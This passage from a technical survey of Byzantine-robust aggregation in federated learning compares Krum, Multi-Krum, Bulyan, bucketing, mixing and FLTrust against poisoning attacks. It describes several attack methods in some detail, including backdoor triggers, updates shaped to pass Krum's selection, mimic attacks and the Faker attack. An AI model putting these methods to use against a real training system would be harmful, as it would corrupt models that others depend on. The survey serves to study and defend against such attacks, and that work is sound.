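| Fashion-MNIST | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Smartphone activity | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Tissue images | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The attack designed for Krum raises its error to 0.90 on all four ten-class tasks, which is no better than guessing. Krum's error barely changes under the attack designed for the trimmed mean, or when the attackers flip the labels in their training data. A researcher who tested Krum on MNIST with only those two attacks would find an error of 0.10 throughout and could easily conclude that Krum was secure.

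Krum resists crude backdoors too. In a test on non-IID MNIST, attackers trained on images with a trigger and multiplied their updates by 100. The backdoor worked every time under averaging but 1% of the time under Krum. Scaling the updates that much puts them far from any honest update, so Krum is unlikely to select them.

The attack built for Krum raised the error to 0.90 on non-IID MNIST with only 10% of clients malicious. In this setting, Krum scores each update by its distance to its 88 nearest neighbours, and at most nine of those can come from other attackers. A malicious update must therefore be close to at least 79 honest ones to be selected, so sending copies of it is not enough. The attack probably works by spreading small shifts over many weights.

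The smartphone data fit this explanation. The model there was a linear classifier with 561 inputs and six classes, so it had only a few thousand weights, and the attack raised Krum's error to just 0.22. But this task also had fewer clients and used real users' data, so the number of weights may not be the whole reason.

These tests favour the attacker by letting it see every client's data and updates and attack in every round. They also favour Krum by giving the server the exact number of malicious clients. Three of the researchers, Minghong Fang, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Zhenqiang Gong, worked on both the attack and the competing defence, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Baruch and colleagues had already found severe damage using a different method and 5% of clients.

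Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, wrote that because Krum picks a single update, they could pursue more ambitious goals than high error. They studied adversarial training, in which clients train on slightly altered images so that the model learns to resist the alterations. Their attackers sent updates that made the model look resistant when it wasn't. On MNIST, the model classified 82% of altered images correctly in the standard test, about the same as without an attack, but 0.29% in a modified test.

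This attack also shows that Krum constrains an attacker. Zizzo and colleagues retrained only the layer with the fewest weights, because when they changed all the weights, their updates were too different for Krum to select. The attack failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan because it needed precise control over the weights, which averaging values from several clients removed.

### Two backdoor results from 2026

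Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether Krum stops backdoors. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), the clients represent airlines that jointly train a model on simulated NASA data to predict engine failure. One of the four clients is malicious and teaches the model to report a failing engine as healthy whenever one temperature sensor's final reading is unusually low.

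Under averaging, the backdoor worked on 94.9% of failing engines, and the model's accuracy on normal data hardly changed. Krum cut the backdoor's success rate to 6.4%. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which are the same rule when there are only four clients, cut it to 49.8%. Even without an attack, Krum raised the typical error in predicting an engine's remaining life from 16.6 to 18.7 flight cycles.

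Krum's guarantee needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, and Mitra and colleagues note that the four in their test are too few. They repeated the test with six clients, which meets that minimum, and Krum reduced the backdoor's success from 45.8% to 3.4%. The benefit therefore does not depend on having only four clients.

The attacker, however, trained normally on tampered data and sent the result, without trying to get past Krum. Mitra and colleagues warn that Krum would probably fail against an attacker who adapted to it, for example by poisoning only a few layers of the model.

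The test with two attackers used four clients and f = 1. With these settings, Krum scores each update by the distance to its nearest neighbour, so it always selects one of the two updates that are closest together. Each attacker multiplied its own honest update by −10, which put the two malicious updates far apart, and Krum usually chose an honest client. If the attackers had sent identical vectors, the distance between them would have been zero and Krum would have selected one of them, whatever the vectors contained. Krum was set to tolerate only one attacker, and its success against two depended on how they behaved.

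Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, tested an attacker who does adapt. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round, three of them malicious, and compared three backdoor attacks under Krum:

| Attack | Backdoor success at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Scaling up the malicious update | 7.91% |
| Limiting the update's size and direction | 75.99% |
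| Shaping the update to suit Krum's selection | 100% |

The attacker in the last row knows that the server uses Krum but cannot see the honest updates. It estimates them from its own data and shapes the malicious update to resemble those Krum would select. Accuracy on normal images was 91.8%, higher than under either of the other attacks.

The first row is close to Mitra and colleagues' 6.4%, and neither attacker took Krum's selection into account. The two studies differ in data, model and number of clients, so comparing them directly proves little. But Subramanian and colleagues kept all of these fixed and changed only the attack, and the success rate rose from 8% to 100%. Whether the attacker adapts to Krum's selection therefore most likely explains the apparent disagreement.

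Their count of Krum's selections is perhaps more revealing than the success rate. Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of 100 rounds under the new attack, up from 9. Since three of the ten clients were malicious, picking a client at random would have given about 30. Making Krum filter no better than chance was enough for the attackers, because each selection gave them the whole step and the backdoor survived the honest rounds in between. With one malicious client per round, the backdoor still worked on 98% of images.

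The attack depends on the attackers' data being similar enough to the honest clients' data to give good estimates, and Subramanian and colleagues expect it to work less well when honest updates are tightly clustered. It reached 97.65% success against the trimmed mean, although they had not designed it for that rule. Averaging several values for each weight, as the trimmed mean does, stops the attacker from controlling the whole step, but that alone did not prevent the backdoor.

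## From one selected update to an average of several, 2017 to 2026

Using one client's update lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. In Cao and colleagues' tests without attackers, the model trained with Krum misclassified 54% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 16% under plain averaging. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, which also guard against attackers but use values from many clients, had error rates of 24% and 25%. Krum also did worse than plain averaging on every other task, though by a smaller margin. Its error rate was 24% against 10% on tissue images, and 12% against 3% on smartphone activity.

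Part of the loss comes from noise in the single selected update, which averaging several updates would reduce. Another part may come from differences between clients' data. On MNIST, Krum's error was 10% and averaging's was 4%, whether or not the data were IID, so noise probably explains most of that gap. Cao and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 only with non-IID data, where half of each class's images went to a tenth of the clients, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 54% is due to each cause.

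### When no client is typical

Krum is meant to select the most typical update, but there may not be one. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) illustrates this with clients that hold either −1 or +1. Suppose 21 honest clients train a model with one weight, and 11 send −1 while 10 send +1. The average is −0.05, so the model should hardly move. With f = 4, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its 15 nearest neighbours. An update of −1 has ten neighbours with the same value and five at a squared distance of 4, so it scores 20. An update of +1 scores 24. Krum selects the lowest score and outputs −1. As long as the clients keep sending these values, the model learns nothing from almost half of them.

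Larger batches would not help, because the two groups differ in their data and not just by random error. The coordinate-wise median also returns −1 here, so the problem extends beyond rules that output one client's whole vector.

Karimireddy and colleagues found the same effect with 20 honest clients on a version of MNIST in which each digit had fewer images than the one before. Krum reached 97.95% accuracy when the clients' data were IID and 89.90% when they were not. They interpret accuracies below 90% in this test as a sign that the model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

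An attacker can make this worse without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, all the malicious clients copy one honest client's update. Inspecting that update cannot expose the attack because the update is genuine, and the copies lower its Krum score. With 5 malicious clients among 25, Krum's accuracy was 90.36% on IID data and 37.33% on non-IID data. Plain averaging still reached 92.73% on the non-IID data because the copied update made up only six of the 25 averaged.

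### Multi-Krum: averaging the best scorers

The simplest fix is Multi-Krum, which scores the updates as Krum does but outputs the average of the m updates with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case m = 1.

In the seven-client example, where five honest clients send values from 0.8 to 1.2 and two attackers send 5.667 and 29, Multi-Krum with m = 5 selects the five honest updates and outputs 1.0. In the example with 21 divided clients, Multi-Krum with m = 17 selects all 11 updates at −1 and six of those at +1, and outputs −0.29. This is much closer to the true average of −0.05 than Krum's output of −1.

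Multi-Krum tolerates as many attackers as Krum, and the extra averaging adds almost nothing to the computing time. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimated that, with no attackers, Multi-Krum averaging m = n − f − 2 updates needs about n/m times as many steps as plain averaging. With 100 clients and f = 10, it would therefore train at 88% of the speed of plain averaging.

The server still has to choose f. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a drawback of both rules and proposes a defence that does not need f. According to Bareilles and colleagues, Multi-Krum has largely replaced Krum in practice. They cite several comparisons in which it was both faster and more robust.

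### Bulyan: checking each weight separately

Multi-Krum still measures whole vectors, so a malicious update can hide a large error on one weight. If such an update is one of 16 selected, averaging divides the error by 16. That is little help when the error can be more than a thousand times the usual size. Bulyan, the rule El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed alongside their attack on Krum, adds a second stage to deal with this:

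1. Run Krum, move the winner to a selected set, and repeat on the remaining updates until the set contains n − 2f.
2. For each weight, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

With 20 clients and f = 4, the first stage selects 12 updates and the second averages four values per weight. At least eight of the 12 updates are honest, so the median for each weight lies within the range of the honest values. An extreme value on one weight is far from that median and is left out of the average, even if the rest of the client's update looks normal.

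El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan's output on any weight differs on average from an honest client's value by at most a fixed multiple of the typical error on one weight. Under Krum, the possible difference grows with the square root of the number of weights. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 30 honest clients and nine attackers, Bulyan reached the same accuracy as averaging only the honest updates.

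However, Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers than Krum: 24 among 100 clients, compared with 48. To tolerate f attackers, it needs at least 4f + 3 clients, because Krum must still have enough updates after many rounds of removal. The computing time stays of order n²·d, since the server can reuse the distances it has already calculated.

Bulyan also discards a lot of what honest clients send. With 39 clients and f = 9, as in the tests, it averages only three values per weight. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' runs without attackers, it learned more slowly than plain averaging when clients used small batches. The difference became small at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. A later version, Multi-Bulyan, replaces each update in the second stage with a Multi-Krum average. El Mhamdi and colleagues put its speed at (n − 2f − 2)/n of plain averaging, or 78% for 100 clients and f = 10.

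These steps do not make the result more representative. If the 21 divided clients use Bulyan with f = 4, the first stage selects 13 values, each −1 or +1. The median is one of these two numbers, and the five values closest to it are all equal to it, so Bulyan outputs −1 or +1, just as Krum does. Bulyan also failed to protect against the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues applied to every weight, because each shift was within the normal range for its weight.

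### Bucketing: averaging before selection

Karimireddy and colleagues handle non-IID data by averaging updates before selecting among them. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and gives the averages to Krum or another robust rule. If s is 2, the 21 divided clients form ten pairs and one single. About half the pairs contain one client of each kind and average exactly 0, and Krum will usually select one of those averages.

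In general, the expected squared distance between the averages of groups of s honest clients is s times smaller than between individual updates. The shuffle changes each round, so no client's data go unused for long. The table gives accuracy in per cent with non-IID data and groups of two. The columns without an attack use the unbalanced MNIST data, and the mimic columns use balanced data and 5 malicious clients among 25.

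| Aggregation rule | No attack | No attack, with pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |

Bucketing improves all three robust rules, but Krum gains less than the others when there is no attack and remains far behind plain averaging under the mimic attack. Krum still outputs the average of only one pair, which is a small sample of the 25 clients. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend a different rule, centred clipping, which limits how far each update can move the result away from a starting guess.

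Bucketing lets one attacker corrupt the average of a whole group. Suppose four of 20 clients are attackers and the server averages updates in pairs. In about 69% of random pairings, the attackers fall into four different pairs, so four of the ten averages are malicious. Krum's original guarantee needs at least 11 vectors to tolerate four malicious ones, so it applies to the 20 separate updates but not to the ten averages.

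The theorem for bucketing followed by Krum has a similar limit, since it requires the malicious share to stay below a quarter after grouping. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, the largest permitted group size is one, which leaves the updates unchanged. The mimic test used pairs with a fifth of the clients malicious, so the theorem does not cover the improvement it showed for Krum. Pairing does reduce computation, because Krum has half as many vectors to compare and about a quarter as many distances to calculate.

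### Nearest-neighbour mixing: averaging with similar updates

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that bucketing reduces the differences between honest inputs only on average over the random draws, and that an unlucky draw can make matters worse. Their alternative involves no chance. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update xᵢ with

yᵢ = the mean of the n − f updates closest to xᵢ, including xᵢ itself.

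The server then applies Krum or another robust rule to the mixed vectors y₁ to yₙ.

In the seven-client example with attackers at 5.667 and 29, each honest client's five closest values are the five honest ones, so mixing changes all five to 1.0. It changes the attackers' values to 1.97 and 7.59, and Krum outputs 1.0. For the 21 divided clients, mixing changes −1 to −0.29 and +1 to +0.18. Krum then outputs −0.29, the same as Multi-Krum with m = 17.

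Mixing takes time of order n²·d, like Krum, and does not reduce the number of vectors. Allouah and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. Ordinary training without attackers reached 98.0%. Under attack, the three versions of Krum reached the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Attack | Krum | Bucketing, then Krum | Mixing, then Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
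| Small shift on every weight | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| Reversed honest average | 10.3 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Flipped labels | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Reversed own gradient | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
| Mimic | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

An attacker can choose among these attacks, so the lowest figure in each column matters most. Mixing raises the lowest accuracy from 10.2% to 70.1%, while bucketing raises it only to 36.1%. These figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

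Mixing does not always help. With the geometric median, it lowered accuracy under the small-shift attack from 92.0% to 81.3%, but it improved the worst result across the five attacks from 57.9% to 75.3%. That is a reasonable trade if the server does not know which attack to expect.

### The robustness coefficient

Experiments cover only the attacks someone has thought of. The robustness coefficient measures the worst case over all of them. Bareilles and colleagues define it for an aggregation rule F as

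κ* = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄ₛ‖² / [ (1/(n − f))·Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄ₛ‖² ].

Here S is a set of n − f clients, x̄ₛ is the mean of their updates, and the sum runs over the clients in S. The supremum, or worst case, covers every possible list of updates and every possible S, because the server does not know which clients are honest. The definition excludes the trivial case where all the updates in S are equal. If κ* is 4, the rule's output is at most twice as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update is. The definition requires no assumption about the clients' data.

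Allouah and colleagues had introduced a looser version, in which κ can be any number large enough to make the inequality hold. They also showed that if clients compute exact gradients and the learning rate suits the smoothness of the error function, the squared length of the gradient at the final model is at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks as training continues. G² is a bound on how much the honest clients' gradients differ. Halving κ therefore halves the part of the bound that remains after long training.

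No rule can reduce the coefficient to zero if there may be attackers, because the server cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest client with rare data. For any rule, κ* is at least f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 for n = 20 clients and f = 4.

For nearest-neighbour mixing, Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule with coefficient κ has a new coefficient κ′ of at most

8f/(n − f)·(κ + 1).

This bound has the best possible order of magnitude when attackers are a small share of the clients, but its constant is large. With n = 100 clients, f = 5 of them malicious, the upper bound for Krum falls from about 6.2 to 3.0. With 20 clients and f = 4, it rises from 7.8 to 17.5, because the factor 8f/(n − f) is below 1 only when fewer than a ninth of the clients are malicious. The factor was about 2.5 in the test with 17 clients, so the theorem does not explain the large improvement there.

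### The 2026 bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum

For Multi-Krum, Bareilles and colleagues prove that κ* is at most

(n − f)/(n − 2f) · min{ (√2 + 1)², ( √((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m )² }.

With m = 1, the first term in the braces is smaller, and the formula gives their bound for Krum. With 20 clients and f = 4, that bound is 16/12 × 5.83, or about 7.8. The second term is smaller only when m is at least 10, so the bound shows no benefit from averaging fewer than half of the updates. At m = 16, the largest value the theorem allows, the second term is (0.866 + 0.707 + 0.25)² = 3.32, and the bound is about 4.4.

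They also construct cases that show how large the coefficient must be at least:

| Rule, with n = 20 and f = 4 | Lower bound on κ* | Upper bound on κ* |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 16 | 1.33 | 4.43 |

Multi-Krum has a clearly better guarantee, but these bounds do not prove that Krum is strictly worse. Krum's true coefficient could be 2 and Multi-Krum's 4. With 100 clients and f = 10, Krum's range of 1.20 to 6.56 still overlaps Multi-Krum's range of 0.50 to 2.62 with m = 90.

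The cases behind the lower bounds show that either rule can do better than the other. In the case for Krum's bound, nine honest clients send 1, seven honest clients send 0, and four attackers also send 0. The attackers make 0 the majority value, so Krum outputs 0, although the honest average is 0.56. Multi-Krum outputs 0.31, which is closer to that average.

In one example, 12 honest clients send 0, four others send −1, and the attackers send a value just below 1. The honest average is −0.25. Krum outputs 0. Multi-Krum selects the 12 zeros, then fills its last four places with attackers' updates because they are slightly closer to 0 than −1 is. It outputs about +0.25, which is twice as far from the honest average as Krum's result.

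### Was this the first proof for Multi-Krum?

In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues published a theorem stating that Multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient for m up to n − f − 2, the same property that Blanchard and colleagues had proved for Krum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that every selected update lies, on average, in a cone around the true gradient, and that the average of vectors in a cone stays in the cone. Bareilles and colleagues later called their own result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust and wrote that no theoretical guarantee existed before, which is too broad given the 2019 theorem.

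The 2019 theorem is weaker in several ways. It assumes that honest updates are identically distributed and requires the same low noise as Krum's theorem, so it gives no reason to think that averaging makes the rule more robust. One step of the proof also looks incomplete, because it takes the selected update with the highest score and assumes that this score is no higher than any honest client's. This is true of Krum's single winner, but the last of m selected updates can score higher than honest updates that Multi-Krum selected before it. The comparison holds for the honest updates that were not selected, of which there are at least two, but these tend to be more unusual, so the constant in the theorem may need to be larger.

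*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved a bound for a slight variant of Multi-Krum. It bounds the rule's error relative to the largest distance between any two honest updates. The square of that distance can be up to 2(n − f) times the average squared distance from the honest mean, or 32 times for 20 clients and f = 4. The bound therefore implies a finite but very loose robustness coefficient for the variant. The 2026 paper's advance is a direct bound for Multi-Krum itself that improves as m grows.

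### Malicious updates that pass the filter

If Multi-Krum with m = 16 selects one malicious update, that update has a sixteenth of the influence it would have had if Krum had selected it. In a plain average, an attacker can offset this dilution by sending a larger vector, but in Multi-Krum a larger vector would raise the update's score and probably exclude it. The protection depends on how many malicious updates are selected.

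If Multi-Krum selects the updates from all four attackers among 20 clients, those updates make up a quarter of its average, compared with a fifth of a plain average. Each malicious update it selects also displaces an honest one.

The seven-client example shows how this happens when both attackers send 1.15, which Krum then outputs. Multi-Krum with m = 5 averages the two attackers' updates with the honest values 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and outputs 1.12, still well above the honest average of 1.0. The attackers' updates lower the scores of the honest clients near them, so Multi-Krum leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which would have offset the attack. Mixing followed by Krum also gives 1.12, for much the same reason.

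Selecting more updates can admit attackers that Krum would have rejected. If both attackers send 1.3, Krum chooses the honest client at 1.2. Multi-Krum selects that client first, then both attackers and two of the three honest clients at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Its output is between 1.14 and 1.18, slightly better than Krum's 1.2, but the attackers now contribute to the model directly. That can be enough for a backdoor, and the attack that Subramanian and colleagues designed for Krum in 2026 also succeeded against Multi-Krum.

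## From 2019: the server's own data as the reference

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan compare clients with one another, so they can work only if most clients are honest. If 60 of 100 clients are malicious and send similar updates, the honest clients look like the outliers. Cao and colleagues trace this weakness to the lack of a "root of trust". Any client could be malicious, so when two groups disagree, the server has no independent way to tell which is right. A server with some data of its own can compute a reference that no client can alter.

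Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, who also wrote *Fall of Empires*, proposed Zeno, an early defence of this kind, in 2019. The server uses a small sample of its own data to estimate how much each update would reduce the model's error, subtracts a penalty for the update's length, and averages the updates with the highest scores. Fang and colleagues also tried using a validation dataset to remove suspicious updates, but Cao and colleagues note that this was ineffective in many cases.

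### How FLTrust scores clients

Cao and colleagues released FLTrust in 2020 and presented it at a security conference in 2021. The server's operator collects a small, clean root dataset, typically of 100 examples, and labels it by hand. In each round, the server then does the following:

1. It trains the current model on the root dataset in the same way as a client would, which gives the server's own update, g₀.
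2. It gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)), where cos is the cosine similarity. An update that points 90° or more away from g₀ scores zero.
3. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores:

g = (1 / Σⱼ TSⱼ) · Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ.

The server's update determines the weights and the length, but it is not part of the average.

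Suppose g₀ is (1, 0), an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and a malicious client sends (0.1, −0.995). All three vectors have length 1, so each client's score is the inner product of its update with g₀, 0.8 for the honest client and 0.1 for the malicious one. The server outputs (0.72, 0.42), while a plain average would give (0.45, −0.20). The attacker would gain nothing by multiplying its update by 100, because the server would scale it back to length 1.

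If g₀ is rotated by 60° to (0.5, −0.866) and both clients' updates stay the same, the honest update is 97° from g₀ and scores 0, while the malicious update scores about 0.91. The server therefore applies the malicious update unchanged. A root dataset with the wrong mix of examples could turn the reference this way without any action by the attacker.

Even with the correct g₀ of (1, 0), the attacker could have chosen a better update. The attacker needs a large negative second number to push the second weight down, but making that number more negative lowers the update's score. The best compromise here is about 45° from g₀, at (0.707, −0.707), which scores 0.707. The server then outputs about (0.76, −0.01), so the attacker has cancelled the honest client's change to the second weight.

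### Results with a representative root dataset

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on the same six tasks as Krum, with 20% of clients malicious. They also designed an adaptive attack using Fang and colleagues' method of tailoring updates to the aggregation rule. The attackers knew every honest update and g₀. They started from updates designed to attack the trimmed mean, tried small random changes and moved in the directions that increased the damage. The table gives the share of test examples that the final model got wrong.

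| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Trimmed mean, attack built for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Smartphone activity | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Tissue images | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

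FLTrust's error stayed within 0.04 of plain averaging's attack-free error under every untargeted attack in the comparison. A backdoor attack with scaled-up updates worked on at most 3% of images.

On non-IID MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 100 root examples had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust. A root dataset can therefore be good enough for judging clients' updates even when it is too small to train an accurate model on its own.

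Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the rule to see whether they mattered. When the server kept negative scores instead of setting them to zero, the error on non-IID MNIST was 0.28 without an attack and about 0.90 under attack. Without rescaling, the scaled-up backdoor updates raised the error to 0.94. Adding g₀ to the average with a score of 1 raised the error under the adaptive attack from 0.06 to 0.94, even though the server trusts g₀. The researchers blame the small size of the root dataset, because a full score for g₀ reduces the influence of honest clients with far more data.

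FLTrust does not need an honest majority, because an update's score depends on g₀ and not on how many other clients agree with it. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust tolerated up to 90% malicious clients on non-IID MNIST. In their comparison across all six tasks under adaptive attack, the limits were lower, at roughly 40% on three tasks and 60% on the other three. Adding attackers still increases their combined share of the total weight, even if each has a low score.

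The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The tests also favoured FLTrust, because the researchers built the root dataset by drawing examples at random from the clients' combined clean data and removing them from the clients. Clients keep their data private, so a real server cannot do this.

### A biased root dataset

Cao and colleagues tested what happens when the 100 examples in the root dataset do not match the clients' data, by drawing a growing share of them from a single class. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have ten classes, so a share of 10% means no bias. At 40%, the root dataset contains 40 examples of one class and six or seven of each of the others. The table again gives error rates, and 0.90 is no better than guessing.

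| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | Non-IID MNIST, no attack | Non-IID MNIST, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

On CIFAR-10, a root dataset with 80% of its examples from one class ruins the model even without attackers. This is the clearest case of a reference that is genuine and correctly labelled but unrepresentative. The clients are honest, but the server weights their updates by how well they suit the skewed dataset.

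The row for 60% may be more worrying in practice, because an operator who trained on CIFAR-10 without attackers would see an error of 0.21, close to the usual 0.18, and would probably not suspect the root dataset. The adaptive attack then raises the error to 0.68. On non-IID MNIST, a share of 80% has the same effect, and the error is 0.11 without an attack and 0.90 with one.

Attackers can benefit from the bias without knowing about FLTrust. On IID MNIST with a share of 60%, the attack designed for Krum raised FLTrust's error from 0.05 to 0.89. With an unbiased root dataset, the same attack had no effect.

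A moderate bias does little harm, though. At 20%, double the correct share, no error rate in the table rises by more than 0.01. The tests cover only one kind of mismatch, too many examples of one class. The FLTrust paper suggests collecting root data from employees, as Google has done for Gboard, but employees might type more formally than the public. The root dataset could then differ from the clients' data even with the right classes in the right proportions.

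### What the theory guarantees

Cao and colleagues prove a lemma that links the error of FLTrust's output to the error of g₀. If ∇F is the true gradient and g is the output, then for any number of malicious clients

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3·‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2·‖∇F‖.

Every rescaled update has the same length as g₀, and the weights add up to 1, so their weighted average g cannot be longer than g₀. The distance between g and g₀ is therefore at most 2‖g₀‖, and the distance between g and ∇F is at most 2‖g₀‖ + ‖g₀ − ∇F‖. Since ‖g₀‖ is at most ‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + ‖∇F‖, the lemma follows.

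The bound depends only on the quality of the server's reference, not on the number of attackers, but it is loose. Even if g₀ is exactly right and the first term is zero, the second term allows an error of twice the gradient's length. The bound therefore permits −∇F, which points in exactly the wrong direction.

FLTrust's scoring does rule out this worst case. Every update with a positive score points less than 90° away from g₀, so their weighted average does too. If g₀ is correct, attackers cannot reverse the server's step, however many they are. They may still be able to turn it almost 90° from the true gradient, so that the model makes hardly any progress. To do this, they would have to outweigh the honest clients, which is one reason their number matters in practice although it does not appear in the lemma.

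The lemma feeds into a theorem about the whole of training. It states that the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible model eventually falls below a fixed limit, provided that the following sum is less than 1:

√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL.

Here α is the learning rate, Δ₂ reflects the sampling error of the root dataset, and μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the error function. The proof sets α to μ/(2L²), which makes the last term μ/L and the sum always greater than 1. If μ is a tenth of L, for example, the first term is 0.999 and the last is 0.1, so the bound on the distance grows by about 10% per round instead of shrinking, even with a perfect root dataset.

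This means the theorem places no useful limit on the final error, though training may still succeed. The case for FLTrust therefore rests on the experiments and on its steps staying within 90° of g₀.

### A poisoned root dataset

A root dataset can be biased by accident, but an attacker could also tamper with it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not be robust if the operator collects poisoned examples from the internet or an insider plants them. They answer that 100 examples are few enough for the operator's own employees to create and label. Using employees reduces the risk from outsiders but gives insiders more opportunity to tamper with the data.

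They also suggest a hierarchical root of trust as future work, but they do not test the idea or specify how it would combine data from different sources. The root dataset would consist of several subsets with different levels of trust, and more trusted subsets would have more influence on the aggregation. A server might, for example, give examples written by its own staff more weight than examples from a public collection. This would make the defence less dependent on a single reference, but only if the subsets did not share the same bias and the same insider could not corrupt them all.

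### Different updates with the same score

Even when the reference is accurate and clean, a malicious update can still score well, because a similarity score reduces a whole update to one number. In the earlier example, with g₀ at (1, 0), the honest update (0.8, 0.6) and a malicious update of (0.8, −0.6) both score 0.8. Averaging them gives (0.8, 0), so the malicious update cancels the honest client's effect on the second weight. In a model with a million weights, updates with the same score can differ in far more ways.

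Wang, Hu and Zou (2023), in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, built an untargeted attack called Faker on this observation. The attacker trains an honest model on its own data, then multiplies the weights by different positive factors. It chooses the factors so that the weights differ as much as possible from the honest ones while the defence still rates the model as similar. To save time, the attacker can use one factor for a whole layer.

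A single attacker can do this without seeing other clients' models, but it has to know which defence the server uses. Wang and colleagues worked out versions for FLTrust, Krum and a rule that caps the length of updates, among others. They report that, across seven datasets and eight defences, Faker reduced accuracy 1.1 to 9 times as much as two well-known earlier attacks and was 1.2 to 8 times as fast. Attacking in just one round could be enough to damage the shared model.

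The results for FLTrust need some caution because Wang and colleagues describe both the attack and the defence in terms of whole local models, while FLTrust compares updates. Two models that start a round with the same weights usually still have similar weights at the end, so their cosine similarity can be high even when their updates point in opposite directions. If the tests compared whole models, they used a version of FLTrust that was easier to defeat than the actual method.

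Wang and colleagues propose that the server compute the similarity on a random selection of weights, so that an attacker cannot tailor its update to the exact comparison. They report that this was effective against Faker. It would probably be less effective against changes spread evenly over all weights, because a large random sample would give roughly the same score as the full update.

### Root data left over from earlier training

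FLTrust's main practical requirement is a suitable root dataset, and developers may already have one. They now often take a pretrained model, fine-tune it centrally on data they already hold, and then use federated learning to adapt it to private data. They can keep some of the central data as a root dataset. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested this on a model that recognises ten kinds of simple drawing, such as circles, stars and doughnuts.

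Ten clients with non-IID data trained only the last layer, 12,810 of the model's roughly 971,000 weights. The malicious clients added a small white pattern to some drawings and labelled them as doughnuts. The server kept 1,000 root examples, 100 per class. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after 50 rounds.

| Malicious clients | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
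| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust caused no measurable loss of accuracy on normal drawings and made training only 6% slower. It could not help when every client was malicious, because it then had only malicious updates to average. Perifanis and Pavlidis added a rule that the server should apply its own update if every client scored zero. The clients never all scored zero, because most of each attacker's data was clean and its update still resembled g₀ in most respects.

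Every client received a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. Honest clients scored 0.38 to 0.43 on average and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. With five attackers, the attackers' share of the total weight fell from 50% to 27%. The backdoor's success rate fell much further, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute partly to the rescaling. FLTrust had slowed the backdoor but not stopped it, since the success rate was still rising slowly, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50.

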